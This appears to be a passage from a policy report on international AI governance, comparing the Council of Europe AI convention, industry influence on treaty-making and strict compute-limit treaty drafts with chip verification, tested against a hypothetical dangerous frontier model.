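The Council of Europe has also developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. Its first training course, in June 2025, drew participants from 30 countries. This work is useful but does little to justify a binding treaty, because any state can use the method without signing one.

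### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The strongest argument for the convention is that it is binding. Whether that makes a difference is partly an empirical question. The broadest attempt to answer it, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), combined existing statistical studies of treaties' effects, and its results are discouraging.

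Hoffman and his colleagues searched 11 databases and found 24,096 records, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Of these, 224 were quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus.

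Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect on average. Some may have done harm. The UN convention on children's rights, for example, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit by joining and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

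The team then compared four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Poirier defined these as mechanisms that let a court, committee or similar authority impose a specific sanction or other consequence. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. The researchers' protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned to examine enforcement from the start and did not simply single it out after seeing the results. The planned category was broader, though, and included "naming and shaming".

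Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found no effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the later legal steps do. If so, the AI convention may already have had part of whatever effect it can have.

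The comparison may overstate how much adding sanctions to a treaty would help, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol. To combine very different outcomes, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which measure how clearly a result stands out from chance. A small effect in a large study can therefore score higher than a big effect in a small one. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

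They nevertheless conclude that new treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. That conclusion is too strong for AI. Human rights treaties are especially weak because a government cannot punish another state for abusing its citizens by abusing its own. Limits on frontier models could work more like an arms treaty or a trade deal, since each side could threaten to resume development if the other cheated. The Council of Europe convention, however, is built like a human rights treaty. It has no sanctions, only reporting and oversight, which made no measurable difference in the study.

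The study also compares treaties with the absence of a treaty, not with declarations, so it cannot show whether binding texts work better than non-binding ones. The legal advantages of a binding text depend on what it requires. In the non-binding Seoul commitments, companies promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, but the convention does not require any government to make them do so.

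### The test case under the convention

Suppose the convention is in force and the developer's country has joined it with a declaration like Ukraine's. The provision on testing would not automatically apply to a private developer, because the government has chosen "other appropriate measures". Even if it did apply, it requires testing only "where appropriate" and before first use. It is unclear whether a company's staff are already "using" a model when they try it out internally. If the company tested the model on sealed machines, the research exemption would probably cover the work.

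The duty to share information would be more useful. It applies to research and to private companies, and a model that could shut down hospitals plainly threatens human rights. But the duty has no deadline, and the government could withhold the warning on grounds of national security. That excuse would be hard to challenge, because the ability to break into power grids is also a weapon.

The treaty would not require anyone to stop the release. Parties need only consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, so the government could consider a ban and take no action. The national oversight body would monitor compliance with the treaty's duties, which require little here. If the country had just joined, its first report could arrive two years later, 18 months after the rival was expected to catch up. Other parties could raise the matter at a conference, but could not send inspectors.

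The rival's government would have no duties under the treaty if it stayed out, and it would lose nothing by doing so. If it wanted to join, it might first need an invitation from every existing party. The developer's own government could leave within four months, while the developer was still ahead, but it would have little reason to leave a treaty this weak.

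## How industry shapes binding treaties

A treaty on frontier models would regulate companies directly, unlike the Council of Europe convention, so companies would have much more reason to get involved in the talks. Only governments can vote on a treaty or ratify it, but companies have several ways to influence them.

### How companies reach negotiators

Expertise is probably the AI industry's most important source of influence over binding treaties. Developers know how they trained their models and what happened in their test runs, and no ministry can easily find this out alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know more, and in AI those people often work for the companies that need regulating.

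For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 from outside the companies that develop general-purpose models. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, as a way companies influence policy. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

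Delegations take their instructions from their governments, so a lot of lobbying over a treaty happens at home. Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry.

A government can put company employees on its delegation, which lets them attend closed sessions. After the negotiations, companies can help write the technical standards that determine what a vague treaty requires in practice. If a treaty required only "adequate" testing, the committee that wrote the testing standard would largely decide what developers had to do. Large companies can afford to send engineers to such committees for years, while most campaign groups cannot.

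Finally, a company can threaten to take its business elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though within days he said it had no plans to leave. A treaty weakens this threat if it covers every attractive location, but companies could still move to a major AI power that was left out.

### Telling capture from honest advice

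In Wei and colleagues' definition, regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. A bad rule that officials came up with themselves is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies asked for.

A company getting what it wanted in a treaty isn't enough to show capture, because honest advice can also serve the adviser's interests. The evidence is stronger if the company's wording appeared in the text after private meetings, against the advice of independent experts, and with no good public reason for the change. Outsiders can check honest advice, and it doesn't leave out inconvenient facts.

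Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with technical material in their public comments, though this is a common worry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. But the study covers only public submissions, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in public.

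### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It resisted regulation for about a decade. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and in March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it said it would stop making CFCs.

In later testimony to Congress, DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to a report by an international panel of scientists, which had found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month the company had told senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. The quick reversal is consistent with the report having changed minds at the company.

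Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) put more weight on profit in *There's Money in the Air*. CFCs had become a poor business because the American ban on most CFC spray cans had left factories with spare capacity and kept prices low. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. It also feared a stricter American law that would not bind its European rivals.

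The historian Edward Parson rejects the popular claim that DuPont already had substitutes ready. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says DuPont stopped its research around 1980 and had made no further progress by mid-1986. American producers had endorsed something like a freeze, and they protested furiously when negotiators demanded much more. By his account, the threat of cuts prompted the research, and the important breakthroughs came after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. Parson traces the claim of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article, apparently co-written by Maxwell, that was based on interviews at ICI, DuPont's British competitor.

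The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes by 1986 and wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on research in the late 1970s, then more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, which fits Parson's timing. Most likely, DuPont accepted mild limits because it expected regulation anyway, and later worked out how to profit from strict ones.

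Producers also influenced the treaty's later development. DuPont expanded its output of HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone than CFCs, while ICI moved more quickly to HFCs. Falkner finds that the American and European positions on phasing out HCFCs then diverged in the same way as the two companies' strategies.

### Tobacco and Article 5.3

The governments that negotiated the tobacco convention decided to limit the industry's involvement. American lawsuits in the 1990s had forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a committee of experts used them to show that the companies had spent years trying to undermine the World Health Organization, partly through consultants who hid their ties to the industry.

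Article 5.3 therefore requires parties to shield their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The parties' 2008 guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and to do so openly. Under the guidelines, governments should also reject partnerships with tobacco companies and any offer to help draft laws.

The guidelines are not binding, and some governments own tobacco companies. Companies can also challenge regulation in other forums. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay under an investment treaty over the country's rules on cigarette packets. Uruguay won, but the case took six years.

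The premise of Article 5.3 is that the tobacco industry's interests and the public's cannot be reconciled. That is reasonable for a product that governments want people to stop using. But few governments want people to stop using AI, and they can hardly test a frontier model without talking to its developer.

### The plastics negotiations

UN members have been negotiating a binding treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted 143 fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists registered for the talks in Nairobi in November 2023, 196 in Ottawa in April 2024, 220 in Busan at the end of 2024 and 234 in Geneva in August 2025. Links' *How big oil blocked a plastic pollution treaty*, an article fiercely critical of the industry, adds another 60 in Geneva from packaging and consumer goods companies. Some lobbyists belonged to the official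 delegations of about six countries.

The Geneva talks on a global plastics treaty ended without an agreement. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it. The committee's new chair, Julio Cordano, has since held informal talks. Civil society observers and the media could not attend the round in Bangkok in September 2026, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

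Cordano's latest guide for negotiators includes optional wording that would exclude raw plastic production, or at least the amount produced, from the treaty. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* also objects that the guide requires action on microplastic releases only "as appropriate". Cordano replies that the treaty has to be acceptable to everybody (KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). Delegates can still remove the wording when formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

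The number of lobbyists does not show that they caused the deadlock. Saudi Arabia depends largely on oil revenue and would probably oppose production limits even if no lobbyist attended. The talks have required unanimous agreement, so a few such governments can block a text. A delegation changing its position after company employees joined it would be stronger evidence of industry influence, but attendance counts do not record such changes.

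DuPont could sell a replacement for the product it gave up, but cigarette companies had nothing comparable to sell in 2003. Plastics producers expect limits to reduce their sales. AI companies are divided because some might gain from common limits and others would mostly lose.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

The division became public in September, after Dario Amodei published his plan for a slowdown. The table draws on TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) and Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. The entries in its last column are inferences.

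| Executive | Position | Possible commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down, through outside evaluators, common limits and then international cooperation | Common limits would also bind competitors |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees, and promises to admit outside evaluators | The same |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Agrees; competitors should test each other's models before release | Testing would reveal what competitors can do |
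| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No coordinated slowdown; competition and liability are reason enough for each company to act | Meta would keep control of its own timetable |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No new rules; apply existing liability law first | Slower development could reduce chip sales |

OpenAI went further than endorsing the idea. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop" (Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). It had also paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But Altman said he still expected rapid progress, though slower than it could be.

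Critics suspected self-interest. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026). Several major AI stocks fell by 4 to 8% after Amodei's essay, so investors do not seem to have expected a slowdown to make the industry richer. The drop is weak evidence about Anthropic, whose shares were not yet publicly traded.

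The rules a company would accept matter more here than its motives. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of the company until the others agree. Support for a law that lets a regulator stop the company's next model would be much better evidence of sincerity.

### Lobbying on the EU's AI Act and code of practice

Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes support regulation in public but resist it in private. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but a majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. In Europe, they cite attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for its strictest duties. Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, the AI company he had co-founded.

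The Act left much of the detail for general-purpose models to a code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's legal duties. Thirteen experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants could comment, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, concluded that large technology companies had better access than others and had weakened the text. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

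According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

The evidence that companies had special access is stronger than the evidence of what they achieved with it. Meta refused to sign the finished code, so it did not get everything it wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, which could mean that the code is reasonable or that it requires little of them. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the code could still help shape global rules. But providers keep considerable discretion over how to comply, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and that discretion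 is useful to companies that want to move quickly.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits and found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate influence. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Such claims are sometimes true, so the count shows how often companies and their allies argue against regulation, not how often they capture it.

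### Whether industry influence is bad for safety

Developers understand some of the dangers better than anyone. Much of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 came from the companies responsible, and rules on containing tests would be worse without their engineers' advice. A company that already pays for careful testing has a selfish reason to support rules that make its competitors do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the ozone treaty to a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and suggest that regulators look for similar alliances elsewhere.

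The usual objection to industry influence is that large companies will ask for rules only they can afford to follow. Such rules would hurt competition, but not always safety. An expensive testing requirement that drove out smaller developers would leave inspectors with fewer companies to watch. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that regulation adds much of a barrier when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

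Two other concessions would be worse for safety. One would exempt models that a company uses only internally, although such a model can break into outside systems, as happened in 2026. The other would let each company assess its own models, so the people deciding whether to continue would be those who lose money by stopping.

Industry influence therefore helps most with rules that developers want their competitors to follow, and does the most harm to rules that would let someone else stop the developers themselves. The comparison with DuPont is also weaker than it first appears, because a developer told to halt its best model may have only an older one to sell. Zuckerberg's argument that customers will choose the models they trust is a partial answer. It applies to faults that customers notice, but paying customers may not mind that a model can attack a power grid.

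### A likely treaty and the test case

Governments have not negotiated a treaty like this, so its contents have to be inferred from the EU code, the companies' statements and the voluntary White House Accord. It would probably cover only models above a high computing threshold, and apply most of its duties at release. Companies would publish safety frameworks and hire their own auditors. A standards committee with many industry members would write the tests, and a developer that followed its standard would count as complying with the treaty. The treaty would include exemptions for national security and trade secrets. Companies would also want one set of rules for all markets, which might prevent individual countries from adopting stricter ones.

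The developer in the test case would have to test its model before selling it, and the tests would probably detect the danger, since leading developers already test for hacking ability. But its staff could use the model internally before then. The treaty might require reports of serious incidents but not of alarming test results, because developers would not want to reveal what their unreleased models can do. Other states might therefore hear nothing until the model had caused damage.

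The auditor could confirm the danger but would have no power to stop the release. The board would still make that decision, judging the risk against the company's own framework while a competitor was six months behind.

The treaty might deal better with a rival company in a non-member state. Leading developers would want the rival bound by the same rules, and might press their governments to keep companies from non-member states out of their markets. DuPont similarly supported the Montreal Protocol only with assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. A ban on chip exports to non-members would be harder to get, since Nvidia would lose sales. If the rival's government did join, however, it would accept the same weak duties, so the rival could also carry on after a failed test.

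### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Negotiators could publish every delegate's employer, every meeting with a company and every amendment a company proposes, so that outsiders could trace a clause to its origin. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough. A government that agrees with a company may not be embarrassed when the public learns of the company's influence.

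Conflict-of-interest rules can keep company employees off national delegations and out of the votes that approve standards. They can also require officials to wait before taking a job with a company they have regulated. Birhane and colleagues recommend learning from campaigns against tobacco, including their demands for binding rules on contact between government and industry. For AI, such rules should make contact public instead of ending it. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels include industry experts, but governments decide what to do with their advice. Restrictions on changing jobs have a drawback, because regulators need people with recent experience building frontier models.

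Governments need enough technical staff of their own to tell when a company's advice is wrong. Those staff need competitive salaries, computers powerful enough to repeat a developer's tests, and a legal right to examine the models. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of European experts, one respondent complained that developers had promised the United Kingdom early access for testing and then not provided it. A treaty could require developers to provide that access, including to models they do not plan to sell.

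## A strict treaty with verification, as the standard of comparison

Calling a treaty weak means comparing it with a stronger one. Compared with no agreement, even a duty to publish a safety policy counts as progress. Climate policy has a better reference point, since analysts can compare the emissions cuts states have pledged with the cuts needed to limit warming.

AI has no such benchmark. The nearest substitute is a treaty written to prevent the worst outcomes, whether or not governments would accept it today. One draft from 2025 would pause a model if tests go badly, while another would ban large training runs from the start. Either can serve as a standard of comparison, even if it is stricter than the danger warrants and therefore the wrong policy.

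### A pause that depends on tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines their common parts into a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". The treaty's duties apply when the number of computing operations used to train a model exceeds a set limit, called a compute threshold.

Proposals differ on where to set the compute cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, set it at 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify a cap and leave national AI safety institutes to set and revise it.

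Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure the developer paused. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too. Unlike the CIGI plan, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

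The condition for a pause is unclear when the institutes cannot tell whether a model is too risky. They "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does pose one. For many models they could reach neither conclusion, because the tests are immature. The United Kingdom's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A strict version would have to require a pause when the institutes are in doubt.

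### A ban that comes first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that regards human extinction as a serious risk of building superintelligence with current methods. The restrictions in its draft treaty would apply even if no AI system had failed a test.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
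|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would have covered models already on the market when MIRI published the draft. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about three times the permitted amount of computation to train its V3 model.

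Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The draft would also ban research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

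The United States and China would form the executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. If a state persisted in building superintelligence, parties could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A party could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered chips.

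### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing the misuse of supervised chips. It concludes that finding existing chips is the first of these to become impractical as clusters get smaller.

The search would start with sales records, customs data and building permits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has estimated who owns 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Investigators would still have to locate the chips whose owners are known. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

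Satellites and electricity records can fill part of the gap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building that size. One open-source program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four sites below that level. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

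The next table sets these limits beside MIRI's estimates of how long a cluster would need to reach the banned amount of training.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations | What an observer outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Huge site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
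| 100 | 117 days | Little; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is therefore hard to recognise from above, yet someone could use it to break the ban in less than two weeks. A government might manage to hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

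New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and a treaty could halt production at any plant that refused. Smuggling has already weakened this control. MIRI estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached China illegally. For chips already sold abroad, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections. It also suggests requiring buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which has not been tried.

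### Checking what the chips do

A registered data centre could switch from serving customers to training a banned model within a day. Its electricity use gives some indication of which it is doing, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that readings are hard to interpret if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

Network traffic is more informative. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which an inspector records a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator declares what the chips were doing and must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose secret work on known chips, but it cannot find an undeclared cluster.

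Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work, or require slow cables between chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but large-scale training is impractical. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips can be switched off, which is easy to confirm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that physical inspection is usable now, but that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

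Surprise inspections are meant to deter secret sites. Under MIRI's draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council must first agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no state has ever requested one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

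Insiders may be the best source on a well-hidden project, because even a secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers. MIRI's draft treaty would give informants and their families asylum. Scher, who also worked on that draft, suggests cash rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Such offers would work less well in a country that watches its engineers closely and can detain their relatives.

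### Better algorithms

Progress in methods is the hardest thing to check. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22. Sixteen unregistered H100s could then train it in nine days instead of two years. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would drop by the same amount in about two and a half years.

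The draft bans research for this reason, but research leaves few traces. Scher reports that about half the algorithmic advances behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and MIRI would leave twice that many unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to confirm the most valuable results. Scher lists 28 possible checks, from interviews to automated review of a company's code, and guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research before any treaty takes effect, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

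Spreading a training run over many small sites would make it even harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that chip tracking and whistleblowers would still work in that case, but that searches for large hidden clusters would not.

### The comparison with the nuclear agency

When Norway and Finland launched their September call for an international AI institution, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Anews reports. The call does not mention the agency.

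A UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency a wider role. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. They use seals, sensors and more than 1,400 cameras, and they take environmental samples to look for undeclared nuclear activity.

Much of this routine would suit AI chips, which are also physical, expensive and made by few suppliers. Cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips. The IAEA also compares buildings with their declared designs, and the same check could expose hidden rooms in a data centre. The bargain carries over too: a state gets to use the technology in return for letting others check how it does so.

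Nuclear material is easier to monitor than AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can detect months later, but a training run leaves nothing comparable outside the building. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year. A thief can also steal a finished model by copying it, which is impossible with plutonium.

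The political difference is larger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency with similar rules would inspect countries with few frontier models and leave the two leading countries largely unchecked. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for those two. Under START, for example, the two sides inspected each other's nuclear forces hundreds of times.

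The IAEA also cannot stop a determined government. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, despite the threat of sanctions. MIRI argues that an AI treaty could not allow even one such failure, so its draft treaty includes the use of force.

### Objections

Rival powers would not accept such a treaty now, as MIRI acknowledges. MIRI proposes starting with hotlines and information exchanges and reaching binding limits in stages. Arms control developed this way. Soviet leaders rejected inspections on their soil, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. Moscow accepted regular inspections in a 1987 treaty. There is less time to develop AI agreements, however, and although satellites can count missile silos, they cannot show what software a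 data centre is running. An early AI treaty without inspectors would therefore verify much less than the first nuclear agreements did.

Critics can also say that a strict treaty concentrates power. In MIRI's draft, two governments decide who may train a large model, and they can amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The council is supposed to judge whether a military strike was justified, but it works by consensus, so the country that carried out the strike could probably block a finding against itself. Officials would also interview researchers and monitor where they work. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a successful developer could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a reason to have some treaty if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify giving two states a veto over everyone else. The conditional treaty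 spreads authority more widely, but it relies on each government to restrain its own companies.

A third worry is that a treaty will lock in the wrong threshold. Both drafts allow changes. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes revise it, and in MIRI's draft the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. That power is useful mainly for tightening limits. If a limit proved too strict, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax it, and one of them might prefer to keep a rival's companies idle. MIRI would rather err on the strict side, since a limit set too high could allow an irreversible disaster. A government that considers disaster unlikely will give more weight to the medicines and other benefits that a strict limit delays.

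Training limits may also measure the wrong thing, because they don't count the extra computing that some newer models do while answering to get better results.

### The test case under a strict treaty

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would test the model during its development, before the company's staff came to depend on it. If the institutes found that the model could break into power grids and hospitals, the government would have to make the company pause. The institutes would probably warn their counterparts abroad, although the proposal sets no deadline for doing so. The proposal's main weakness is that the developer's own government would enforce the pause, even though pausing could put the country's lead in AI at risk.

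Under MIRI's draft, the company would probably never have built the model, because a frontier training run would violate the ban. If better methods made such a model possible with less computing, American and Chinese inspectors would be present and the technical body could halt the run. Models built before the treaty are a bigger problem. The draft lets them keep running because MIRI considered the models of 2025 not yet very dangerous. After the break-ins of 2026, negotiators would also need limits on what existing models may do, which MIRI concedes are much harder to verify than a ban on training.

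If a rival stayed outside the treaty, members would refuse to sell it chips and could impose sanctions, which might be enough against a small country that imports its hardware. If these measures failed, MIRI's draft would permit sabotage or air strikes. Its members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but a state that never joined keeps its right to self-defence. Attacking the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so each draft needs both countries to join.

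## Whether a weak agreement leads to a stronger one or takes its place

A declaration or a weak treaty would do little about the model in the test case, so much of its value depends on what governments do next. Supporters think such texts help governments reach firmer rules, while critics think governments use them as a substitute and put firmer rules off.

### The two arguments

The stepping-stone argument has three premises and a conclusion:

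1. Rival governments will accept weak duties now but not strict ones.
2. Carrying out weak duties gives them data on the danger, experience of one another's behaviour and a permanent institution.
3. The lack of these things is a large part of why they refuse strict duties.
4. A weak agreement now therefore makes a strict one later more likely.

The third premise is the most doubtful. If a government rejects limits because it would lose a military or commercial lead, a good secretariat will not change its mind. Better data might, but only by showing that the government itself is in more danger than it thought.

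The substitute argument starts from what moves governments:

1. Governments accept strict duties only under pressure from voters, campaigners or other states.
2. A weak agreement looks like action, so the pressure falls.
3. It also uses up diplomats' time and public attention.
4. Once it exists it is hard to change, and those who have adjusted to its low standards defend them.
5. A weak agreement therefore makes a strict one less likely than if governments had signed nothing.

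This conclusion holds only if the pressure could have produced a strict agreement. Matz-Lück gives a reason to doubt that. According to Villalobos and Maas, she argues that governments choose a vague framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, the deadlock, rather than the convention, may cause the slow progress that follows.

Researchers have seldom tested these claims across many agreements, and most of the evidence comes from histories of individual ones. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, note that few studies examine whether the ambitious but weakly binding goals in environmental treaties have any effect.

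### From the Universal Declaration to the covenants

The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites it as an example of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

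On the same day, the Assembly asked its human rights commission to continue work on a binding covenant. The work took 18 years. Western governments gave priority to civil and political rights, and the Soviet bloc to economic and social ones, so in 1952 the Assembly decided to write two covenants. In 1953, facing senators who feared that treaties would override American law, the Eisenhower administration announced that it would join neither and proposed a programme of reports, studies and advice instead. The commission finished its drafts in 1954, and governments then argued over them for 12 years.

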